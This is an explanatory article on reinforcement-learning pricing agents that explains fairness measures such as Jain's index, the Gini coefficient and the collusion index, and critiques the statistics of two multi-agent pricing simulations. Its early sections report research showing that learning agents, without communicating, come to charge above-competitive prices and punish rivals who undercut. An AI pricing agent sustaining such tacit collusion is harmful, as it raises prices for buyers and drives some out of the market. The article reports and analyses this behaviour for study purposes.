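# Profit and fairness among autonomous pricing agents

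## Pricing agents and three meanings of a fair outcome

A pricing agent is software that sets a seller's prices without a person approving each one. The simplest agents follow a fixed rule, such as staying a little under the cheapest rival or adding a set margin to cost. Others estimate demand from past sales and choose the price with the highest expected profit, and some keep learning from the results of the prices they post. Hotels and airlines have used pricing software for decades, and online marketplaces then spread it to much smaller sellers. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2015 count in which more than a third of the vendors of some 1,600 best-selling Amazon items had automated their prices.

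Firms rarely disclose whether they use such software, so its spread is hard to measure. *Who Uses AI for Pricing?* (Adams, Liu and Miller, Kansas City Fed, 2026) counts US job postings instead. The share of pricing jobs that call for AI skills grew more than tenfold between 2010 and 2024, and firms that were already large in 2010 were much more likely to start hiring for them. A rise of one percentage point in a firm's share of such jobs was associated with sales growth of over 1 percent and markup growth of 0.3 percent. This is a correlation, and the economists suspect that large firms adopt more because they can afford the upfront cost, but it does suggest that the software is profitable for the firms that buy it. The figures don't show how it affects rival sellers and buyers, and whether those effects are fair depends a good deal on what "fair" means.

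### How a learning agent arrives at a price

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. For a pricing agent, the reward is profit. The agent observes the state of the market, usually the prices that it and its rivals charged last time, then posts a price and receives the resulting profit. It uses that profit to update its estimate of how good the price is in that state, then repeats the process. It can learn this way without being given a model of demand or a forecast of what rivals will do.

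Q-learning, a simple version that economists have studied closely, keeps its estimates in a table with one cell for each pairing of a state $s$ and a price $a$. The number in the cell, $Q(s,a)$, is an estimate of all the profit that will follow from charging $a$ in state $s$ and pricing as well as possible from then on, with later profit counting for less. After each period the agent changes a single cell:

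$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the profit just received and $s'$ is the market's new state. The discount factor $\delta$ is the weight on next period's profit relative to this period's, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far new information shifts the old estimate. Suppose the cell holds 3.00, the profit is 0.20, the best cell in the new state also holds 3.00, and $\alpha$ and $\delta$ are 0.15 and 0.95. The new entry is 0.85 × 3.00 + 0.15 × (0.20 + 0.95 × 3.00), or about 3.01. A profit of 0.20 in every period forever is worth 4 at this discount factor, so the update has moved the estimate slightly in the right direction.

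The agent must also try prices that look bad, since it has no other way to find out whether they are. The usual method is to pick a random price with some probability and the best-looking price otherwise, and to lower that probability as the estimates improve.

Q-learning converges on the best policy under fairly mild conditions when a single agent learns in a stable environment. That guarantee does not hold when rivals are learning too, because their experiments keep changing the profit an agent earns from a given price, even if buyers' behavior stays the same. There is no general proof that such a group will settle down, so most of what researchers know about it comes from simulation.

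*Shopbots and Pricebots* (Greenwald and Kephart, 1999) simulated five sellers that used simple adaptive software. Sellers that always chose the best reply to current prices fell into repeating price wars, while sellers that kept moving their price in whichever direction had last raised profit drifted up close to the monopoly price. Two decades later, Calvano and colleagues set Q-learning agents against one another and found that they consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, without being told to and with no way to communicate. More recent work has turned to agents built on large language models (American Antitrust Institute, 2025). These agents typically read an instruction and a record of recent prices and profits, then reply with a price.

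The weak point of the Q-learning results is how slowly the agents learn. At one mid-range setting, they took an average of 850,000 periods to settle. If they set one price a minute, that is about 590 days of uninterrupted play against the same rival in an unchanging market. Calvano and colleagues presented the result as a proof of concept and left the time scale open, but they note that prices begin to rise long before learning is complete.

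### The market in which most experiments take place

Many of the experiments share one simulated market. Each seller offers a single product, the products are similar but not identical, and all sellers post their prices at the same moment. Buyers then divide among them according to the logit demand formula:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{(a-p_i)/\mu}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{(a-p_j)/\mu} + e^{a_0/\mu}}$$

In this formula, $q_i$ is the share of buyers who choose seller $i$, $p_i$ is that seller's price, $a$ is the quality of the products and $a_0$ is the appeal of buying nothing. The parameter $\mu$ measures how differentiated the products are. When $\mu$ is small, nearly all buyers choose the cheapest seller, but when it is large, many stay with the product they like even at a higher price. Each unit costs $c$, so seller $i$ earns a profit of $(p_i - c)\,q_i$.

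The figures below use the four-seller version from *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), an experiment with four language models as the sellers. Quality is 2, the appeal of buying nothing is 0, cost is 1 and differentiation is 0.25.

Two prices serve as landmarks. The competitive price is the one at which no seller gains by changing its own price alone, which economists call the one-shot Nash equilibrium. The monopoly price is the one that maximises the sellers' joint profit. With identical sellers who all charge the same, the demand formula yields a compact condition for each:

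$$p^{N} - c = \frac{\mu}{1-q} \qquad\qquad p^{M} - c = \frac{\mu}{1-nq}$$

A seller that raises its price alone loses some buyers to its three rivals and others who decide to buy nothing, so its best margin is small. If all four sellers raise their prices together, they lose only the buyers who give up on the product. In Lee's market, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Moving from the first to the second raises profit per seller from 0.08 to 0.20, about two and a half times as much. It also raises the share of potential buyers who buy nothing from under 2 percent to nearly 24 percent, so part of the harm from high prices falls on people who don't appear in the sales figures.

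Suppose all four sellers charge 2.05, and then one cuts its price to 1.50. Its margin falls from 1.05 to 0.50, but its share of buyers rises from 19 percent to 68 percent, so its profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34. Each rival's profit falls from 0.20 to 0.08. Jain's index, a measure of evenness that equals 1 when all sellers earn the same profit, falls from 1 to about 0.62. Buyers gain because most of them now pay 1.50, and the share who buy nothing falls from 24 percent to about 9 percent.

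Competition law exists to protect acts like this price cut, yet the cut lowers a score that measures equality among sellers. This conflict is central to the subject, but it arises during the move from high prices to low ones. If the three rivals respond and all four sellers end up at 1.33, profits are equal again, and buyers are better off than they were after the single cut. Sellers can therefore have perfectly equal profits at either the competitive price or the monopoly price.

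A seller may hold its price at 2.05, even though cutting to 1.50 would earn it more at first, because its rivals can retaliate. The cut brings in an extra 0.14 for one period. If the others then drop to the competitive price and everyone stays there, the undercutter earns 0.08 a period instead of 0.20, which wipes out the gain by the second period of the price war. Calvano and colleagues showed that their agents had learned something like this. They forced one of two trained agents to cut its price for a single period. The other agent cut its own price in the next period, and after a brief price war the two had usually returned to their original prices within five to seven periods. In more than 95 percent of cases, the agent that was forced to cut ended up worse off. The same agents priced close to the competitive level when the experimenters removed their memory of past prices or made them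 indifferent to the future, so the high prices seem to depend on the threat of retaliation rather than on a failure to learn.

This is harder to sustain with more sellers. The agents captured 85 percent of the available excess profit (profit above what sellers earn at the competitive price) with two sellers, 64 percent with three and 56 percent with four. These markets were all uniform, meaning that every seller ran the same algorithm. That assumption is convenient but probably describes real competitors poorly.

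### Fair to whom

Seller fairness concerns how evenly profit is divided among competing sellers. In much of the computer-science work on pricing agents, fairness means only this. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing in Supply Chains* (Hazenberg, Ma and colleagues, 2025) measures it by Jain's index among the sellers, and *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing* (Amma, 2026) computes that index and the Gini coefficient on the sellers' profits. A small shop with cheap software may lose out to a chain with better software even though its products are just as good, and if weaker sellers leave, the market may end up with fewer sellers and higher prices. But an uneven division can also have an innocent cause, such as one seller having lower costs.

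Fairness between sellers and buyers depends on how they split the gains from trade. At the competitive price in the four-seller market, sellers collect about 24 percent of the total gain and buyers get the rest. At the monopoly price, sellers collect about 69 percent of a total that is about 13 percent smaller because fewer people buy. Economists usually treat the competitive price as the benchmark, which is sensible but doesn't settle what is just. The model leaves out fixed costs such as rent and the software itself. If those came to 0.10 per seller per period, all four sellers would lose money at the competitive price and some would eventually leave. A little excess profit therefore doesn't prove that sellers are exploiting buyers, but it would be hard to use fixed costs to excuse three-quarters of the monopoly gain.

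Buyers can also compare themselves with one another. *This time it's personal* (Lombardelli and Patel, 2026) distinguishes dynamic pricing, in which prices change quickly, from individual pricing, in which different people face different prices. *What machines taking over pricing means for central banks* (Savagar, Tanaka and Tripathy, 2026) describes more firms using algorithms to adjust prices both over time and across consumers. Individual pricing worries US shoppers most. *Consumer apprehension grows as US retailers adopt AI-assisted pricing tools* (Durbin and D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that social media users wonder whether other people are getting a better price for the same product. Walmart's chief executive, John Furner, has responded that "we price the product, not the person."

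Charging different prices can help the poorer buyer. Suppose a good costs 1 to supply, and one buyer will pay up to 3 and the other up to 1.50. If the seller must set a single price, it does best at 3, where it earns 2 and the second buyer goes without. With separate prices of 3 and 1.40, it earns 2.40, the second buyer gets the good, and nobody is worse off. But if the second buyer would pay up to 2.20, the best single price is 2.20, both buy, and the first buyer keeps a benefit of 0.80. Separate prices of 3 and 2.20 would then transfer that 0.80 to the seller, and the second buyer would gain nothing. The effect therefore depends on who would have bought at a common price, which a seller's own data will show far better than a regulator's. The logit market cannot be used to study this effect because every buyer in it faces the same four prices.

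Buyer fairness covers how well buyers do relative to sellers as a group and relative to one another. A market can do well on one of these and badly on the other, and dividing profit evenly among sellers ensures neither.

### The measures and their limits

Jain's index comes from computer networking, where engineers wanted to know whether users were getting equal shares of a line. Jain, Chiu and Hawe (1984), in *A Quantitative Measure of Fairness and Discrimination for Resource Allocation in Shared Computer Systems*, defined it for $n$ users who receive amounts $x_1$ to $x_n$:

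$$J = \frac{(x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n)^2}{n\,(x_1^2 + x_2^2 + \dots + x_n^2)}$$

The index runs from $1/n$, when one user has everything, to 1, when all have the same. If $k$ of the $n$ users share everything equally and the others get nothing, the index is $k/n$, so a value of 0.10 can mean that a tenth of the users have everything. The minimum depends on the number of users, which matters when comparing markets of different sizes. A score of 0.50 is the worst possible in a market of two sellers but near the middle of the range in a market of ten.

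The Gini coefficient, familiar from statistics on income, adds up the gaps between every pair of sellers and divides by the total:

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} |x_i - x_j|}{2n\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i}$$

The Gini coefficient is 0 when all shares are equal and rises as they diverge. For three sellers with profits of 5, 3 and 1, the sum is 9 and the sum of squares is 35, so Jain's index is 81 / (3 × 35), or 0.77. The gaps between each pair of profits are 2, 2 and 4. The Gini formula counts each gap twice, so the coefficient is 16 / (2 × 3 × 9), or 0.30.

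For the division between sellers and buyers, most economists in this field use the collusion index, which expresses excess profit as a share of the most that joint monopoly would give:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^{N}}{\pi^{M} - \pi^{N}}$$

Here $\bar{\pi}$ is the average profit per seller, and $\pi^{N}$ and $\pi^{M}$ are the profits at the competitive and the monopoly price. An index of 0 means competitive profit and 1 means monopoly profit. Consumer surplus looks at the same division from the buyers' side. It is what buyers would have been willing to pay minus what they paid, and under logit demand it has an exact form, up to a constant:

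$$CS = \mu \ln\left(\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{(a-p_j)/\mu} + e^{a_0/\mu}\right)$$

Applied to the four-seller market, with surplus set to zero for buyers who have nothing to buy, the formulas give these results:

| Prices | Profit per seller | Jain's index | Gini coefficient | Collusion index | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 1.33 | 0.08 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.02 |
| All at 2.05 | 0.20 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.36 |
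| One at 1.50, three at 2.05 | 0.34 for one, 0.08 for the others | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| All at 3.00 | 0.03 | 1 | 0 | −0.40 | 0.02 |

Three of these markets have perfect scores on both measures of evenness, although their consumer surplus ranges from almost zero to 1.02. Neither formula includes a term for buyers. Buyers are better off in the one market with an imperfect score than in two of the three with perfect scores.

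The last row shows how the collusion index can mislead. At a price of 3.00, far above the monopoly level, most buyers have left and sellers earn less profit than under competition. The index is therefore negative, which could be mistaken for fierce price-cutting, even though buyers are worse off than under a full monopoly. Lee reports the average price beside the index for this reason. Any study that gives the index alone deserves some caution when the value is near zero or negative.

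The two measures of evenness also don't depend on the scale of profits. Profits of 500, 300 and 100 give the same 0.77 and 0.30 as profits of 5, 3 and 1. Jain, Chiu and Hawe wanted this property because a measure of sharing should not change when the unit does. But three sellers close to bankruptcy can therefore have the same scores as three sellers growing rich.

Equal shares are not always fair, as Jain and colleagues recognised. In one of their examples, a customer who pays twice as much as another should receive twice as much. They therefore divide each share by what its holder is entitled to before computing the index. If the three sellers in the example deserved profits in the ratio 5 to 3 to 1, perhaps because of their costs, the adjusted index would be 1. However, someone must decide what each seller deserves, and studies of pricing agents generally compute the unadjusted index.

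Losses distort Jain's index and the Gini coefficient the most. Jain and colleagues require every amount to be zero or more, which is safe to assume for shares of a network but not for profits. If the three sellers make losses of 5, 3 and 1, Jain's index is still 0.77, because squaring removes the minus signs, while the Gini coefficient becomes −0.30. If two sellers earn 5 and 3 and the third loses 7, the total is 1, Jain's index falls to 0.004, far below its supposed minimum of a third, and the Gini coefficient rises to 8 on a scale that normally stops short of 1. Amma reports that one of the algorithms in that three-seller simulation lost money on average, with a Jain's index of 0.17 and a Gini coefficient of −1.08. Amma interprets these values as poor fairness, but three sellers can produce either value only if at least one of them made a loss, and in that case neither measure indicates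 how evenly profits were shared.

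## A retail simulation in which every seller uses the same algorithm

In March 2026, Amma published a comparison of four learning algorithms in a simulated retail market and concluded that there is a tradeoff between profit and fairness, with fairness measured only among sellers. MAPPO earned the most, while MADDPG divided profit most evenly. Amma therefore recommends MAPPO where profit is the main goal and MADDPG where fairness is. If the tradeoff is real, sellers earn less when profit is divided more evenly, but the published figures provide little evidence for this.

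### The simulated market

In each episode, three sellers each set a price every month for 24 months. Every price must stay within 30 percent of a reference price. Amma trained each algorithm for 400 episodes and repeated the training with ten random seeds, the numbers that determine a run's chance events. All three sellers used the same algorithm in each run, so the results describe four markets, one for each algorithm.

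Sales come from a demand model that Amma fitted to real transactions in the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Online Retail* dataset. It holds 541,909 records from one British online shop, covering 1 December 2010 to 9 December 2011. The shop mainly sells gifts, and many of its customers are wholesalers. The records contain no rival's prices and no costs, so Amma had to assume how buyers move between three competing sellers and what each unit costs (70 percent of the selling price). Because the records cover little more than a year, almost every calendar month appears only once, and a model fitted to them can't easily tell a seasonal peak from growth.

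### From independent learners to shared training

Q-learning keeps a table with a cell for every price, which is impractical when a price can take any value in a range. The four algorithms in this study use neural networks instead. Each seller has an actor, a network that turns what the seller observes into a price. A second network, the critic, estimates how much profit will follow. The critic learns from the profits the seller earns, and the actor shifts towards prices with higher estimated profits.

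The baseline is IDDPG, short for independent deep deterministic policy gradient. "Deterministic" means that the actor gives one price for each situation. During training, the algorithm adds random variation to that price so that the seller tries others. The seller stores each price and its result in a memory, and the critic trains on random samples from it. "Independent" means that each critic uses only its own seller's observations and prices, and treats rivals as part of the market.

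As with Q-learning, this causes problems when the rivals are learning too. Suppose a price of 10 earns a profit of 4 when a rival charges 11, but only 1 when the rival charges 9. If the rival moves from 11 to 9 during training and the critic's input doesn't include that price, a price of 10 appears to become less profitable for no reason. The memory now holds both results, and their average of 2.5 is wrong for either rival price. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) identified this as a basic weakness of independent learning and proposed MADDPG, the multi-agent version of the same algorithm, as a remedy.

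In MADDPG each seller still has its own critic, but during training that critic sees what every seller observes and what every seller charges. It can store "10 against 11 earns 4" and "10 against 9 earns 1" as separate facts, and both stay true however the rival's strategy changes. After each period, the critic for seller $i$ moves its estimate towards this target:

$$y_i = \pi_i + \delta\, Q_i(x', a'_1, \dots, a'_n)$$

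Here $\pi_i$ is the profit just received, $\delta$ is the discount factor and $x'$ is what all the sellers observe next. The prices $a'_1$ to $a'_n$ are what the sellers' actors would post given $x'$. To calculate the target, the training program has to run every rival's actor as well as the seller's own.

Engineers call this arrangement centralised training with decentralised execution. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a design principle rather than a single algorithm. Training may use information about the whole market, but each agent must then act on its own observations, without the critic. Lowe and colleagues did not consider access to rivals' policies a very restrictive assumption, since those policies are often available in a simulation. They also showed how an agent could estimate them from rivals' behaviour. The assumption is much stronger for real shops, because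 three competitors would have to give their data and pricing software to a common trainer before they began to compete, or guess at one another's strategies.

MAPPO, or multi-agent proximal policy optimization, also uses a critic that sees the whole market during training, but its learning rule is different. The actor assigns probabilities to prices, and the sellers use them to gather a batch of new results. The critic estimates how much profit each situation should have brought. If a price did better than that estimate, the difference, called the advantage, is positive, and the actor makes that price more likely. To prevent sudden jumps, the algorithm maximises a clipped score:

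$$\min\left(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\right)$$

In this formula, $A$ is the advantage and $\rho$ is the new probability of the price divided by the old one. Suppose a price had a probability of 0.30 and a positive advantage, and $\epsilon$ is 0.2. The score rises until the new probability reaches 0.36 and then stays constant, so raising the probability further on that batch has no benefit. The actor then discards the batch and gathers another.

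Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, tested MAPPO on teams whose members all receive the same reward. Rival sellers need separate rewards, because rewarding each with the total profit of all three would train them to act as a cartel. One way to keep the rewards separate is to use a common critic with a separate output for each agent, as in *EU-ETS under attack?* (2026), a study of the power sector under carbon pricing. Yu and colleagues also let identical agents share a single actor network. In a pricing study, this would push sellers towards similar prices, and probably similar profits, whatever else the algorithm did.

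MASAC is a multi-agent version of soft actor-critic, a method that rewards an agent for randomness as well as for profit. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) explains that DDPG's actor picks one definite action, while a soft actor picks at random from a range of actions and tries to keep that range wide. This is meant to encourage exploration and make learning more stable. How well it works depends on the weight given to randomness, because a seller that is rewarded too much for varying its prices will keep posting poor ones.

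### How large the differences are

| Algorithm used by all three sellers | Average profit | Jain's index | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.12 |
| MADDPG | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| IDDPG | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| MASAC | Below zero | 0.17 | −1.08 |

The claimed tradeoff is based on the top two rows. MAPPO earns about 15 percent more than MADDPG, but MADDPG scores 0.02 higher on Jain's index and 0.01 lower on the Gini coefficient.

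Many different divisions of profit give the same index score, so this example assumes that the three profits are evenly spaced and that the averages in the table are per seller. The MADDPG sellers would then earn about 0.59, 0.79 and 0.99, and the MAPPO sellers about 0.63, 0.91 and 1.19. In this example, even the poorest seller earns more under MAPPO, so a seller who cares only about its own income would have no reason to prefer the MADDPG market, even though it scores as fairer.

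The profit gap may not exist at all. The standard deviation of profit across seeds is about 0.7, which is nearly as large as the averages themselves and hard to square with Amma's description of MAPPO as having low variance. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, recommend Welch's t-test for comparing two learning algorithms. It divides the gap between the averages by the standard error of that gap, which is a measure of how far chance alone would usually move it:

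$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/N_1 + s_2^2/N_2}} = \frac{0.91 - 0.79}{\sqrt{0.7^2/10 + 0.7^2/10}} \approx \frac{0.12}{0.31} \approx 0.38$$

With ten runs of each algorithm, $t$ would have to reach about 2.1 to be significant at the 5 percent level. If MAPPO and MADDPG were equally profitable, a gap of at least 0.12 in either direction would appear in about 70 percent of such comparisons. The 95 percent interval for the true gap runs from roughly −0.54 to 0.78, so MADDPG could well be more profitable. Detecting a true gap of 0.12 four times out of five would take more than 500 runs of each algorithm.

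Amma gives no interval for the fairness gap, so readers can't test it in the same way from the published averages. A difference of 0.02 would mean little unless the fairness scores were fairly steady across seeds, and the profits varied widely.

A statistically significant result wouldn't settle the matter either. Colas and colleagues give an example in which Welch's test showed a significant difference between two sets of five runs (p = 0.031), although the two algorithms performed equally well. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, warns that reinforcement learning is sensitive to its settings and starting point, and that an algorithm can settle on a poor policy without any sign that something is wrong.

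*Graph-Attentive MAPPO for Dynamic Retail Pricing* (Neelakanta Pillai Santha Kumari Amma, 2025), an earlier paper by the same author, uses a better method for such comparisons. It compares two versions of MAPPO over 15 seeds and reports intervals for the paired differences. Both versions face the same chance events within each seed, which removes much of the noise. The newer version won in 10 of the 15 seeds, which is encouraging but not decisive, since a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 30 percent of the time. The agents in the 2025 paper are 60 products of a single retailer, so Jain's index measures how evenly profit is spread across one shop's catalogue, not fairness between competitors.

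### The comparison with independent learners

Amma's averages for IDDPG are evidence against a tradeoff between profit and fairness. Sellers using MAPPO and MADDPG both earned more profit than those using IDDPG, and their profits were more even on both measures. If fairness reduced profit, IDDPG should have been the most profitable of the three profitable markets, because it was the least fair.

This pattern is also uncertain. The 0.29 profit gap between MAPPO and IDDPG is the largest among the three algorithms, but it is still less than one standard error if IDDPG's results vary as much as the others'. The difference in Jain's index, 0.78 against 0.94 or 0.96, looks more substantial, but it is also reported without an interval.

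Part of the improvement in evenness may come from how the index is calculated. Jain and colleagues proved that giving everyone the same extra amount raises the index unless all shares are already equal. If the IDDPG sellers' profits were evenly spaced, they would be about 0.22, 0.62 and 1.02. Adding 0.29 to each would bring their average up to MAPPO's and raise the index from 0.78 to 0.89, even though the gaps between the sellers would not change. Weaker competition could therefore raise the index if it led to higher prices that added the same amount to each seller's profit, at buyers' expense.

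It is also unclear how much of the improvement is due to shared training. MADDPG differs from IDDPG mainly in the information its critics receive, so comparing the two is a reasonable test. MAPPO also has a different learning rule, and the study includes no independent version of MAPPO to separate the two effects. Yu and colleagues ran such a version on their cooperative games, and it often performed about as well as MAPPO. Lyu, Xiao and colleagues likewise found in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that a centralised critic is not always an advantage. MADDPG is also a dated comparison. According to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it is no longer widely used because newer methods such as MAPPO often perform better.

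The training was also short. Each seller set 9,600 prices over 400 episodes of 24 months. By comparison, Yu and colleagues trained MAPPO for up to 10 million steps on one set of games, about a thousand times as long, and Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning agents took an average of 850,000 periods to settle. The results may therefore show which algorithm learns fastest at the start rather than where each market would end up. The sellers may not have had time to learn to keep prices high by punishing price cuts.

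### The market that lost money

MASAC's Jain's index of 0.17 is below a third, the minimum for three sellers with non-negative profits. To see why that minimum holds, square the sum of the three profits, which gives the three squares plus twice the product of each pair:

$$(x_1+x_2+x_3)^2 = x_1^2+x_2^2+x_3^2 + 2(x_1x_2+x_1x_3+x_2x_3)$$

A Jain's index of 0.17 among three sellers requires at least one to make a profit while another makes a loss. The index divides the square of the sellers' total profit by three times the sum of their squared profits. If no seller loses money, or if all three do, the product of any two profits is never negative, so the square of the total is at least as large as the sum of the squares and the index is at least a third.

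The Gini coefficient of −1.08 is negative because the three sellers lost money overall, which puts a negative total in its denominator.

Even if the two scores describe a single set of profits, they do not show which sellers lost money. Profits of 0.71, −0.80 and −0.91 give scores of 0.17 and −1.08, and so do profits of 0.25, 0.12 and −1.37, although the first market has one profitable seller and the second has two. If the scores are averages over ten seeds, they show even less about individual sellers' profits.

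De Battisti, Porro and Vernizzi (2019), in *The Gini coefficient and the case of negative values*, explain that once some values are negative, the coefficient no longer measures concentration, only variability relative to the average. They also show that the two usual fixes, replacing negative values with zero or dropping them, lose information. Replacing the losses with zero in the first set of profits gives a Gini coefficient of 0.67. Dropping them gives a coefficient of 0, because only one seller is left. For a market like this, listing the three profits would be more useful.

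Low prices alone do not seem to explain MASAC's losses. If unit cost is 70 percent of whatever price the seller charges, every sale makes money. If it is 70 percent of the reference price, the lowest permitted price exactly covers it. Amma suspects that MASAC priced too aggressively because it overestimated the value of some prices and was sensitive to the weight on randomness, but some other part of the simulation, perhaps a penalty or a rescaling of profits, probably contributed. Colas and colleagues recount earlier work in which different implementations of the same algorithm, with the same settings, gave drastically different results, so one failed implementation is weak evidence against MASAC as a method.

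### What buyers paid, and who chooses the algorithm

The study does not report consumer surplus or compare prices with competitive or monopoly levels. MAPPO's higher profit could come from responding better to seasonal demand, which might not harm buyers, or from charging them more. Amma examined how much prices moved and how often sellers undercut one another, and took moderate movement without excessive undercutting as a sign of healthy competition. That reading is generous, because sellers who had settled on high prices would also rarely undercut one another. The 30 percent limit caps how far prices can rise above the reference, but the simulation's designer imposed it, so it is not evidence that the algorithms restrain prices.

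Other simulations do include the missing benchmarks. *Learning Market Competition in Shared Spectrum* (2026), which studies competing wireless providers, calculates both the competitive outcome and the outcome if all the providers coordinated. It then defines a "price of collusion":

$$PoC = \frac{SW^{NE}}{SW^{Collusive}}$$

The ratio divides social welfare at the competitive equilibrium by social welfare under full coordination. If social welfare means consumer surplus plus profit, the ratio for the four-seller logit market described earlier is about 1.16. Full coordination reduces consumer surplus in that market by nearly two-thirds, but the ratio stays low because most of what buyers lose goes to sellers and remains in the total. A retail study would need to report consumer surplus separately to assess fairness to buyers.

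Amma's advice also assumes that someone can choose the algorithm for every seller, which no single seller can do. The 0.91 average for MAPPO and the 0.96 evenness for MADDPG each come from a market where all three sellers run the same algorithm. A marketplace that supplied pricing software to every shop on its site could make that choice. A shop that installs MAPPO on its own might face two rivals running IDDPG, or one running MADDPG and one following a fixed rule. The study includes no mixed markets, so we can't use it to estimate what that shop would earn.

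## A supply-chain simulation that mixes learning sellers with fixed rules

In July 2025, Hazenberg and colleagues, most of them at the University of Amsterdam, published a simulation comparing eight groups of four sellers. Some groups mixed sellers that used learning algorithms with sellers that followed fixed rules like those in ordinary business software. Groups made up entirely of learners took in far more revenue than the all-rules group but divided it less evenly. When one learner faced three rule-followers, the sellers' revenues stayed almost perfectly even. The revenue gains deserve little weight, however, because the simulated buyers hardly react to price.

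### The sellers and their software

All four sellers start with the same five products, the same costs and the same prices. They set prices once a week, and an episode lasts 104 weeks. Each line-up had eight runs of 30 episodes. Sales come from a forecasting model trained on *Online Retail II*, which contains two years of records from a British online gift shop, about twice the period Amma's data covers.

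The rule-based sellers use five pricing rules. One adds a fixed markup to cost. Another sets the price 1 to 5 percent below the average for competing products, subject to a minimum margin. A third keeps the price close to its past level, a fourth moves it up and down with recent sales, and the fifth raises it in busy seasons.

The learners use MADDPG, MADQN or QMIX. MADDPG, which trains each seller's critic on information about the whole market, gave the most even profits in Amma's comparison. MADQN, or multi-agent deep Q-network, gives each seller its own Q-learning program with a neural network in place of the table. The network trains on random samples of the seller's past results and moves its estimate towards this target:

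$$y = r + \delta \max_{a'} Q^{-}(s', a')$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received and $Q^{-}$ is an older copy of the network. The program updates that copy only occasionally, so the target does not shift at every step. A MADQN seller in this study chooses among price changes from −10 to +10 percent and learns only from its own observations. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues note in *QMIX* (2018) that independent learners of this type often do surprisingly well in practice, even though they are not guaranteed to converge.

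QMIX was Rashid and colleagues' alternative for teams whose members share one reward. They tested it on groups of combat units in the video game StarCraft II. Each member has its own Q-network, and a mixing network combines the members' values into a total, subject to one condition:

$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0$$

Raising one member's value therefore never lowers the total. If every member picks the action that looks best to it, the team gets the joint action with the highest estimated total. The method works less well when one member's best action depends on what another does at the same moment.

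Rival sellers should not share a reward. The Amsterdam team's diagram of its QMIX agent shows the network mixing the values of different products within one seller's catalogue. In that design, a seller coordinates its own five prices while competing with the other three sellers.

The learners' reward is the change in revenue minus a penalty that grows with the square of the price change, so none of them maximises profit directly. When demand is sensitive to price, this reward could lead a seller to charge less than the most profitable price, because extra sales add to revenue even when they cost more to supply than they bring in.

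### Revenue and evenness in the eight line-ups

| Line-up | Jain's index | Average revenue per seller |
|---|---|---|
| Four rule-followers | 0.99 | £22,817 |
| Four MADDPG | 0.88 | £89,861 |
| Four QMIX | 0.70 | £393,121 |
| Four MADQN | 0.58 | £997,669 |
| One MADDPG, three rule-followers | 0.99 | £75,734 |
| One MADQN, three rule-followers | 1.00 | £945,045 |
| Two MADDPG, two QMIX | 0.64 | £213,682 |
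| Two MADDPG, two MADQN | 0.53 | £709,224 |

In the first four rows, evenness falls as revenue rises. Four MADQN sellers took in nearly 44 times as much as four rule-followers, but their Jain's index was 0.58, compared with 0.99 for the rule-followers. Some of these gaps in evenness are too large to attribute to chance, unlike the fairness gap in Amma's study. If Hazenberg and colleagues' reported margins are standard deviations across the eight runs, Welch's test gives a $t$ of about 4.4 for the difference in evenness between MADDPG and MADQN. It gives only about 1.4 for the difference between QMIX and MADQN, so it is unclear which divides revenue more evenly.

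The team's test of the revenue gains could not have reached significance. They used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between paired results by size and then considers their signs. With four pairs, one for each seller, there are 2⁴ = 16 equally likely patterns of signs if the software has no effect. Only two patterns give every difference the same sign, so the lowest possible two-sided p-value is 2/16, or 0.125. The team report this value and blame the small sample, but no result from four pairs could have been stronger. Pairing the averages of the eight runs would have allowed a p-value as low as 2/256, or about 0.008.

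The appendix defines Jain's index on each seller's revenue. It also defines market share as a seller's share of total revenue. Because the index does not depend on scale, it would give the same score for revenue and market share over the same period. But it can give a very different score for profit. Suppose two sellers pay £5 a unit. One sells 100 units at £6 and the other sells 95 at £12. Their revenues of £600 and £1,140 give an index of 0.91, but their profits of £100 and £665 give 0.65.

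Seller fairness depends on how evenly sellers divide profit, so the published scores are probably too high for the markets where prices differed most. The score of 0.58 for the four MADQN sellers may well overstate how evenly they divided their profits.

### How identical sellers end up unequal

The four MADQN sellers have the same software, products and costs, so any difference in their revenue must start with chance. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, notes that random elements in training are likely to make initially identical algorithms diverge. Each seller tries its own random prices and learns only from its own results. A seller that happens to try several increases early on learns that they are profitable, while a rival that happens to try cuts has less evidence about high prices.

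In this market, the seller with the higher price earns more because it loses few sales. In other markets, it can earn less. In *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025), identical learning agents sometimes settled into a cycle of prices in which, in most sessions, the one with the higher price lost all its sales and earned nothing. But the two agents' profits were nearly identical when averaged over all sessions with that cycle. Identical sellers may therefore have equal chances and still end up with very unequal profits, and averaging each seller's profit over many runs before computing Jain's index would hide that inequality.

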